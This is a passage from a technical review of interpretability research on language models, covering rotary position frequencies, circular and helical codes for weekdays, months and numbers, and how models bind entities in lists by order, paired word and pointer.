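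The two cases show only that rotation alone doesn't guarantee decay, which Li also concludes. They don't show how real heads behave, because trained queries and keys are neither constant nor random. The older view still appears in papers such as *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention*, which states that closer tokens get higher scores in rotary attention, all else being equal.

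A model can learn to penalise distance. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) made the rotary frequencies trainable in models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. One pair of dimensions came to dominate the positional part of the attention scores, and it lowered them as distance grew. This pair needed about 2.2 times the training length to complete a full turn, so it made less than half a turn within any training text. In ordinary rotary models of the same size, no single pair dominated.

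### Fast frequencies and the previous token

Barbero and colleagues also looked at which frequencies Gemma 7B uses. Each head has 128 pairs, and the base is 10,000. A pair cannot contribute more than the product of the lengths of its query and key arrows, so they measured these lengths on ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest arrows on average. The fast pairs mattered mostly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using them. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever those tokens are.

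Fast pairs suit this job because moving one token changes the fastest pair's angle by a full radian, but the slowest pair's by only about a ten-thousandth of one. To build a previous-token head, give every token the same query $\psi$. Give every token the same key as well, namely $\psi$ turned forward by one token's worth of rotation. The key at position $j$ then points where the query at position $j+1$ points, and the score before scaling is

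$$\sum_r \lVert \psi_r \rVert^2 \cos\big(\omega_r (i-1-j)\big),$$

which is largest at $j = i-1$.

Suppose the head used only the fastest pair, with $\lVert\psi_0\rVert^2 = 10$ and no scaling. The previous token scores 10, while the tokens on either side of it score 5.4 and get about 1% as much attention. But the token seven back scores 9.6, because it is six radians from the previous token, which is almost a full turn. Gemma's second pair turns 0.93 radians per token and would give that token only about 7.6, so using several fast pairs together makes the head much less likely to confuse the two. Lengthening $\psi$ then brings the previous token's weight as close to one as desired. Leaving out the extra turn in the keys gives a same-token head.

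In a short example, Gemma's first-layer same-token head followed this recipe more closely than its previous-token head did. The same-token head gave the current token scores of roughly 70% to 80% of the maximum for arrows of that length. The previous-token head gave the previous token only 18% to 45% of its maximum, though its scores for the current token were near zero. Barbero and colleagues could not explain what a same-token head is for, since it mostly repeats what the residual stream already carries, and they suggest it may be a training "bug".

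*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that gave, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token a fixed number of places back, from zero to four. Before rotation, the queries or the keys of these heads (sometimes both) pointed in almost the same direction for every token. The heads mostly kept their pattern when the prompt was 6,000 random tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on meaning. Fast and medium rotation frequencies contributed most to the peaks in attention.

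The tokens' own vectors vary much more than these queries and keys do. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a common direction, which the query and key matrices extract. Qwen adds a constant vector to each query and key that is much larger than the differences between tokens.

A single head with no positional encoding (NoPE) cannot concentrate on the current token, or on the previous one, in every sequence. When a start marker is followed by the same word twice, the head at the third token gives the second and third tokens equal scores, because their keys are identical. Neither can get more than half the attention. In a rotary head, the two keys point in different directions after rotation, so their scores can differ. The proof applies only to a head working alone, as in the first layer, because later layers can use position information from the causal mask.

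### Slow frequencies and content

To find a token by its content, a head needs an attention score that hardly changes with distance. Slowly rotating pairs of dimensions provide this, and Barbero and colleagues think Gemma uses them to match tokens by meaning.

Their clearest example is Gemma's apostrophe head. Its fast pairs appear to detect an apostrophe one token back. Its default, attending to the start marker, comes from a slow pair that makes only a quarter turn over Gemma's full 8,000-token context. Before rotation and scaling, this pair adds about 25 to the score of the start marker and subtracts about 85 from the score of an ordinary token. One head can therefore use fast pairs for position and a slow pair for content. (Over a long enough text even a slow pair drifts out of alignment, which limits how far this can work.)

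If slow pairs carry content, they should not need to rotate at all. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs and leaves the rest unrotated. They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on held-out text:

| Position signal | Wikipedia | Flan instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
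| All pairs rotate, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All pairs rotate, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% rotate | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% rotate | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% rotate | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations did not hurt performance, and it helped slightly on Wikipedia. But the gain on the instruction data was under 0.001, and stopping the fastest quarter also slightly improved the Wikipedia result. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model doesn't need the slowest rotations than that they hurt its performance.

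Karypis and colleagues found the same small advantage for $p = 0.75$ at every model size except the smallest. When they made the frequencies learnable, the slowest ones moved close to zero during training. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) finds that rotating as little as 10% of the dimensions gives nearly the same training loss as rotating all of them. This seems to conflict with the last row of the table, so it remains unclear how few rotated pairs are enough.

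Google has since adopted p-RoPE. According to the model card *Gemma 4 31B*, the Gemma 4 models apply it in their global layers, which can attend to the whole text. A blog post, *Gemma 4* (2026), gives the fraction as 25%. The remaining layers attend only within a sliding window of nearby tokens and do not use p-RoPE.

### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the division by how a head's scores change when the query is fixed and the earlier tokens' vectors are swapped around. The head acts positionally on that input if the score at each position stays the same regardless of which vector is there, and symbolically if each vector keeps its score regardless of its position.

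A head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in the score at a position when the vectors move, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change in a vector's score when it moves. Urrutia and colleagues proved that the scores $\lambda$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}} .$$

If both terms are small, the scores hardly differ and the head attends almost evenly.

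To measure this in real models, they wrote prompts with 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped two sentences and compared the average attention at the two places before and after. Suppose a head gives the first place 0.4 and the second 0.1. If these values stay the same after the swap, the head's positional score is 1. If they become 0.1 and 0.4, its symbolic score is 1. The scores are cosine similarities, so in both cases the other score is 0.47, not zero.

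In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues also scored each frequency separately and found that slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. This pattern held across the model's heads, and the small Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models gave similar results. A head's balance between the two behaviors shifted with where the sentence being asked about appeared, so the labels are not fixed properties of a head.

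In some heads, the very fastest frequencies scored high on both measures, which means near-uniform attention. This does not necessarily contradict the fast previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, because the measurement averages attention over whole sentences. The fastest pair makes about one turn in a sentence of six tokens, so averaging may hide a preference for a single token.

Urrutia and colleagues then trained tiny models with one layer, one head and one frequency on inputs of 32 tokens plus a query. They varied the frequency from zero to one full turn over the whole input. In the index task, the query gives a position and the model must return the symbol there. In the retrieval task, the query gives a symbol and the model must return the number attached to it. The index task needed the faster frequencies in this range, while retrieval needed slow ones or no rotation. Only the frequency differed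 between the models, so it must have caused the difference in performance.

When the frequency was too slow for the index task, accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the input. When it was too fast for the retrieval task, accuracy was lowest for answers near the beginning or end.

A third task requires both abilities. The queried symbol appears more than once, and the model must return the number attached to its last occurrence. A head with one frequency failed, but a head with two succeeded when one pair of dimensions did not rotate and the other rotated slowly enough. In the constructed solution, the fixed pair matches the symbol and the slow pair gives a slightly higher score to the more recent match.

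### How slow is slow?

Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, tested the division by intervening in a larger model, Qwen3 4B. For each head, they removed one pair's contribution from the scores and measured how much the attention weights changed. They then restored the contribution without its rotation. Heads that retrieve relevant text from far back depended mostly on the slowest pairs, and stopping those pairs from rotating usually made little difference. Other heads depended on a band of moderately slow pairs and all faster ones, and the rotation of those pairs mattered. Many heads did both, so the division separates frequencies more cleanly than it separates heads.

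Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object to treating slow frequencies as non-positional. A slow pair still changes the score with distance, only more gradually. They argue that training selects frequencies to fit the distances that matter in the data. A pair can rank distances from near to far only up to half a turn, or $\pi/\omega$ tokens, because after that its arrow starts coming back. If relevant information lies up to $W$ tokens away, the fastest frequency that stays unambiguous is

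$$\omega^* = \frac{\pi}{W},$$

and they prove that, among the unambiguous frequencies, this one separates the relevant distances best.

They tested the rule on sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, divided into blocks of $B$ tokens that shared a hidden value. A two-layer model had to predict the number 16 tokens back. It used slower frequencies when the blocks were longer, even though the target was always 16 tokens back. The average frequency was about $3.02/B$, close to the predicted $\pi/B$. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a one-layer retrieval model, in which the useful frequencies depend on how far back the head has to attend.

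The rule also fits the dominant pair that Karypis and colleagues found, which took 2.2 training lengths to complete a turn. If relevant information can lie anywhere in a training text, $W$ is the training length, and the best pair under the rule takes two training lengths.

The same frequency can carry position in a model trained on long texts but mainly content in a model trained on short ones. In small models that Shi and colleagues trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the band of moderately slow pairs completed a full turn every 2,650 to 4,080 tokens or so. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens moved the band to pairs with a turn of about 6,280 tokens.

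They then stopped two pairs in this band from rotating in a trained model. Its average score on retrieval tasks fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, while its performance on common-sense questions was unaffected. A model trained from the start with no rotation in this band, or in any slower pair, scored 30.2% on the same retrieval tasks. The first model relied on those rotations, but a model could learn the tasks without them.

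## Circular and helical representations of days, months and numbers

Besides the rotation that engineers built into rotary embeddings, language models learn circular representations of quantities in the text, such as the day of the week or the last digit of a number. In principle, a model could add by rotating these representations, but it is harder to establish whether models actually do so.

### A circle compared with a direction

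The simplest way to store a quantity is along one direction. The model adds $z\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $z$ is the value. A circular feature needs two directions at right angles, $u$ and $w$:

$$r\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; w).$$

The angle $\theta$ encodes the value, which leaves the radius $r$ free for something else, such as how strongly the feature is present.

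For weekdays, number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and give day $n$ the angle $2\pi n/7$, so that neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Saturday is day 5, at 257.1 degrees. Two days later means a further two sevenths of a turn, or 102.9 degrees:

$$R\!\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\cdot 2\pi\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(5\cdot 2\pi/7)\\ \sin(5\cdot 2\pi/7)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos 2\pi\\ \sin 2\pi\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

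If the days are numbered from Monday as 0, Saturday is 5, and moving two days forward around the circle leads to the point for Monday. On a line, the same sum gives $5+2=7$, which doesn't correspond to any day, so the model would also need to subtract seven.

Two directions may hold two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, which would make them reducible. A code with one direction per dog breed would also be reducible, because its directions are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine, so they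 are not independent, and both are non-zero at most angles.

### Finding the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder, which has to rebuild each activation from only a few dictionary entries, would cover a circle with many similar entries instead of two perpendicular ones. So they grouped entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored how irreducible each resulting cloud of points was. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each group, the values lay in order around a circle in the second and third principal components, while the first component mostly measured intensity. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

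One test of whether models use the circles for days and months has 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 like "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, although it has both circles.

They then intervened on the token that names the day or month, using a probe fitted to the top five principal components to locate the circle. They moved the activation to another day's angle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in one of Mistral's early layers, and the answer followed the angle. The interventions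 stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

The circle therefore contains enough information for later layers to identify the day named in the prompt. But a model would pass the same test if it converted the angle to the day's number and then added in an entirely different way.

### Addition as rotation in a small transformer

The idea that transformers add by rotating comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They reverse-engineered one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, which means finding the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$, such as 113. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same algorithm. For a frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ is a whole number, the network represents $a$ by $\cos\omega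 a$ and $\sin\omega a$, and represents $b$ the same way. Its attention and MLP layers then combine these into $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$, using the same angle-addition formulas as for the 2017 sine waves. Here both angles come from the input, so the network has to multiply sines and cosines of $\omega a$ by those of $\omega b$.

The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

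$$\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c = \cos\omega(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right remainder.

With $p=113$ and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the runners-up score 0.998, so a little noise would cause errors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks used three to eight frequencies. A wrong answer rarely scores well on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing individual frequencies. Later work named it the "Clock" and found small transformers that solve the same task with a different algorithm.

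### The number helix

Pretrained language models also represent numbers periodically. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the embeddings of whole numbers have strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition, these components were critical for the answers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes a code for digits that arranges the ten values in a circle. The two accounts overlap because a component with period 10 encodes the units digit and one with period 2 separates odd from even.

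Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, add a straight line to the circles. They model the activation at a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\,\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^{\top},$$

where a matrix $C$, fitted by regression, places these nine quantities in the residual stream. One circle and a line would make an ordinary helix, the shape of GPT-2's position table. Here four circles share one line.

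Take $37+48$. If the model adds by rotation, the angles on each circle add up, and full turns drop out:

| Component | 37 | 48 | Sum | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | 85, 185 |
| Line | 37 | 48 | 85 | numbers near 85 |

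On the period-100 circle, 84 and 86 are only 3.6 degrees from the correct answer, 85. They are 36 degrees away on the period-10 circle and 180 degrees away on the period-2 circle, so the circles with shorter periods help separate 85 from its neighbors. The linear component separates 85 from 185, which falls at the same point on all three circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that got 80.5% of two-digit sums right, adds numbers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer.

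To measure how much of this the model uses, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and inserted an activation standing for the original one. They recorded how far the score of the original answer rose, before the softmax. These are the averages at the best layer for each kind of insertion:

| Inserted activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The original, complete | 8.34 |
| Helix (four circles and a line) | 7.21 |
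| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Nine powers of the number | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect, falling 1.13 points short. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of nine functions alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the activation harmed the model roughly as much as removing the whole activation.

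For addition, the line contributes only 0.38 points beyond the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's linear code is too noisy for exact sums, and their preliminary tests support this. Other tasks seem to use more than the circles. When the model had to divide by 5 and round down, the nine powers did exactly as well as the helix (4.55), and the principal components did better than either (5.24). The components also did better for multiplication by 1.5. The model's representations of numbers evidently contain some information that the helix leaves out, plausibly a code for rough size.

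The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 take in two helices and output a third, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplications of sines and cosines that are the central step of the Clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also explained less of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding $6+8=14$ as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. The model does this even though it represents months on a circle, which would make rotation the obvious method.

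The model combines the month and the offset in the layer 18 MLP. Just before that MLP, swapping either one at the last token changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. Just after it, swapping the month worked about 80 percentage points less often. Yet a probe could not reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The last token's activation at layer 18 represents a number. Copying the relevant part of this activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying it from the question about six months after August into an addition prompt made the model answer 14 or sometimes 114. These numbers share a position on a period-100 circle, and calendar sums never need a hundreds digit. Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The representation also distinguishes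 sums of 3 and 15, though both mean March. For "twenty months after October" the model gives the wrong month, but the transferred sum can still be the correct 30, so some of its errors arise in the conversion to a month.

Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the MLP left it at 86%. The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. This result comes closer to explaining the missing step than the work on GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input, and in the calendar tasks about 17 of the 28 take the month or day from one reading and the offset from the other. The angle-addition formulas need products of this kind. In ordinary addition, though, both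 readings mix both numbers, so the match with the formulas is not exact.

These results are consistent with the earlier interventions on weekdays. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the day's own token in early layers, where it identifies the day. The addition happens in later layers, at a different token and in a different representation. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may still add by rotating its circles.

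### Why the circles appear

If Llama doesn't rotate the month circle, it is less obvious why it should have one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to which words appear near each other in text. They start from word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate

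$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would by chance.

Suppose that for two months this value depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Then each row of the 12-by-12 table is the previous row shifted by one, and the principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The coordinates of month $m$ come in pairs,

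$$a_n\cos\tfrac{2\pi n m}{12}, \quad a_n\sin\tfrac{2\pi n m}{12}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

and if co-occurrence falls off exponentially with time, the amplitudes $a_n$ shrink as $n$ grows. The first pair draws a circle, and the later pairs add smaller ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, should give an open rippled curve instead, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for character counts.

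Karkada and colleagues found that months form a circle and years form a curve, both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years break the symmetry. When they set all co-occurrences between months to the level expected by chance, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" are also tied to the seasons. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and Gemma's activations match them only in shape. Still, word embeddings form the circle without doing any calendar arithmetic, so finding a circle in a model is not evidence that the model computes with it.

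Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distance along such a curve means. They assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values' vectors is a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values, such as the number of days between two dates. For vectors $v$ and $v'$ of length one,

$$\lVert v - v'\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,g(d^2) \approx -2\,g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

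Each small step along the curve is then proportional to the corresponding change in the quantity, so the length of the curve between two points is proportional to the difference between their values, however much the curve bends.

Dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI supported this, with a correlation of 0.97 between length along the curve and the distance between dates around the year. Years in GPT-2 small were in the right order, but the more recent ones were too far apart. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 by replacing each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, using 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. They chose this scale after the plain one failed, so the result is weaker support for the theory. The stretching also conflicts with a strict version of Karkada and colleagues' symmetry, under which any two years a decade apart should be equally similar. Modell and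 colleagues' observation that Mistral's weekday and month circles weave up and down in three dimensions fits that theory better, because it predicts similar ripples.

Even if a model's activations for the seven weekdays lie on a circle, the points between them may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activation towards Monday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B using clock times. These shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and adding "very rainy" had a similar effect. They then moved the activation partway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving the activation along a direction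 off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output also changed in steps, staying nearly constant close to each day and changing quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes, which may explain why earlier researchers saw a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The theory of Modell and colleagues allows for this, since a quantity with seven values needs only seven points.

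### Periodic codes and split numbers

Periodic patterns in number embeddings can be as misleading as circular ones. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from transformers to word embeddings. The same peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

They therefore also trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding, scoring them so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on a 300-million-parameter transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance after the LSTM was trained on the same text, although its period-10 peak was larger than the transformer's.

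A toy encoding shows how this can happen. It adds each number's last digit to the number formed by any preceding digits, so 4, 13 and 22 all become 4. The average value still rises by one with each last digit, which produces a period-10 peak, but no probe can tell those three numbers apart. In the LSTM, too, the differences between numbers with the same last digit are much larger than the differences between last digits. Remainders are readable partly because of the surrounding text. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers between documents before training a transformer, its score for remainders after division by 10 fell from 85 to 29, but the peaks remained.

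All the helix results concern numbers that fit in a single token, which are 0 to 361 in GPT-J and 0 to 999 in Llama 3.1. Gemma 2 makes each digit a separate token, so it would have to combine tokens before it could place a multi-digit number on a helix. Karkada and colleagues found an effect of this split in Gemma 2 2B, where 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors because they share their last two digits.

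Splitting numbers into several tokens can also push a model towards a periodic code. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits cut into three-digit tokens. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the model must output 300 for the last token, the remainder of 1,300 after division by 1,000, and carry one into the token before it. Every output token is a problem in modular addition, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the trained models. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the model did not have to work with remainders. The codes then varied with the training method and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

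The periods also depend on the number system. In models trained on addition in base 15, probes could read a number's remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they found no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how addition splits into smaller problems. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

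## Order: which item came first and what belongs with it

Given the list "Ann has the cup, Ben has the plate, Cal has the bowl", a model asked "What does Ben have?" has to pair Ben with the plate, but it doesn't need to know any token's index. Adding an unrelated sentence before the list changes the absolute position of every token in it, but Ben is still the second person and still has the plate.

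Researchers once doubted that language models needed much word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on sentences with shuffled words. After fine-tuning, the encoders did almost as well as normal models on standard language tests. In *Word Order Does Matter*, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that such models still held some information about the original order, partly because the shuffling had kept the pieces of each word together. They also found other tests that do require word order. Shuffling would ruin the question about Ben, since "Ben has the cup, Ann has the plate" uses the same words as the true statement.

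### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair a matching label. For pair number $k$, the activations at the name and at the object are

$$h_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{object}} = g(\text{object}) + b'_k ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ depend only on the words, and the binding vectors $b_k$ and $b'_k$ depend only on which pair it is. To answer the question about Ben, the model looks for the object whose label matches Ben's.

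They tested this mainly in LLaMA 30B, with texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. They averaged over many texts to find the difference between the second country's label and the first's, then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. A model choosing at random between the two countries would have been right about half the time, so the intervention must have swapped the pairs. Swapping the labels on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

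Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the rotary positions of the two names' activations, and the answers hardly changed. The model therefore doesn't match pairs by token position when it answers, though it may have used position earlier to assign the labels. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they examined had binding vectors, but they also found a question-answering task that models solve in another way.

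### A code for order

The labels that bind items together are ordered. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked about one box. They applied principal component analysis to the activations at the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers, one direction tracked whether the box came first, second or later in the list.

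Moving the first box's activation along this direction changed which object the model said was in that box. In one list the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model correctly answered coffee at first, but after one to six steps it answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, respectively. The repeated "map" and the missing "coat" suggest that each place in the list covers a range of values and that the steps didn't always match those ranges. In the running example, moving Ann's activation one step should make the model match her with the plate, and moving it two steps should make the model match her with the bowl.

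To separate order from position, Dai and colleagues put filler of various lengths before the list. The value along the direction correlated strongly with a box's place in the list and hardly at all with the number of filler tokens. This pattern was nearly as clear when the text only mentioned boxes and objects without saying which object was in which box. So the direction mainly encodes order, and the model can pair items by matching their order. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends this order code to a grid, with one index for the entity and another for the relation.

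The model seems to get this order by counting facts rather than names. In "Ann and Ben have the cup. Cal has the bowl.", Cal is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, compared the activation after a question about such a person with the average activation for each place in the list. In at least 96% of cases, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place.

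Zhou also measured how the last token's activation changes when the question switches from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average change to a new list of four facts, with different names and objects, made the model answer with the corresponding fact 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did. The code is therefore shared between texts, though less cleanly in Llama. In training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, the activation at first depended on the name in the question. By 42 billion training tokens it depended on the order of the facts, although the model still got only half the answers right.

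### Place, paired word and pointer

Retrieval by place in the list explains models' answers well when there are two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine this method with two others. They also look up the item that appeared with the word in the question, such as whatever appeared with "Ben", and follow a pointer that leads directly to the answer's token.

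The pointer is useful because of the causal mask. The activation at "Ben" can't contain anything about the plate, which comes later. But the activation at "plate" can hold a pointer back to "Ben", which the model can retrieve when it processes "plate" in the question "Who has the plate?" In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on questions of this kind fell to 6% when the word in the question couldn't attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12.

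All three methods normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which they disagree. With a fourth person added to the running example, the texts could be:

- Original: "Ann has the cup, Ben has the plate, Cal has the bowl, Dan has the jug. What does Dan have?"
- Alternative: "Ben has the cup, Ann has the bowl, Cal has the plate, Dan has the jug. What does Ann have?"

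They copied the last token's activation from the alternative text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The answer then reveals what the activation carried:

| What the copied activation carries | New answer |
|---|---|
| Place: the second item | plate |
| Paired word: Ann | cup |
| Pointer: the bowl | bowl |
| Nothing that affects the answer | jug |

The copied activation might have contained the word "bowl" itself rather than a pointer to it. A further test used an alternative text whose answer didn't appear in the original. Copying the activation at the same layer did not produce that answer, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

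With 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on place for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, place alone determined only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The paired word and the pointer mattered more in the middle. The pointer dominated when the answer was the first item in its group, and the paired word dominated when it was the last. Results were similar on two tasks for nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and two of the models showed the same pattern on eight more tasks.

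Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three methods in one formula. If place, paired word and pointer favour groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\} .$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the chosen place, and its width $\sigma$ depends on where that place is in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of one item. The formula was fitted to part of the patching data for Gemma 2 2B, on sentences about musicians, and its predictions were compared with the model's answer probabilities on the rest. The predictions averaged 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Retrieval by exact place alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability. Keeping all three terms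 but replacing the bell curve with a single exact place gave 0.85, so the curve's spread is an important part of the account.

### Why the middle blurs, and longer lists

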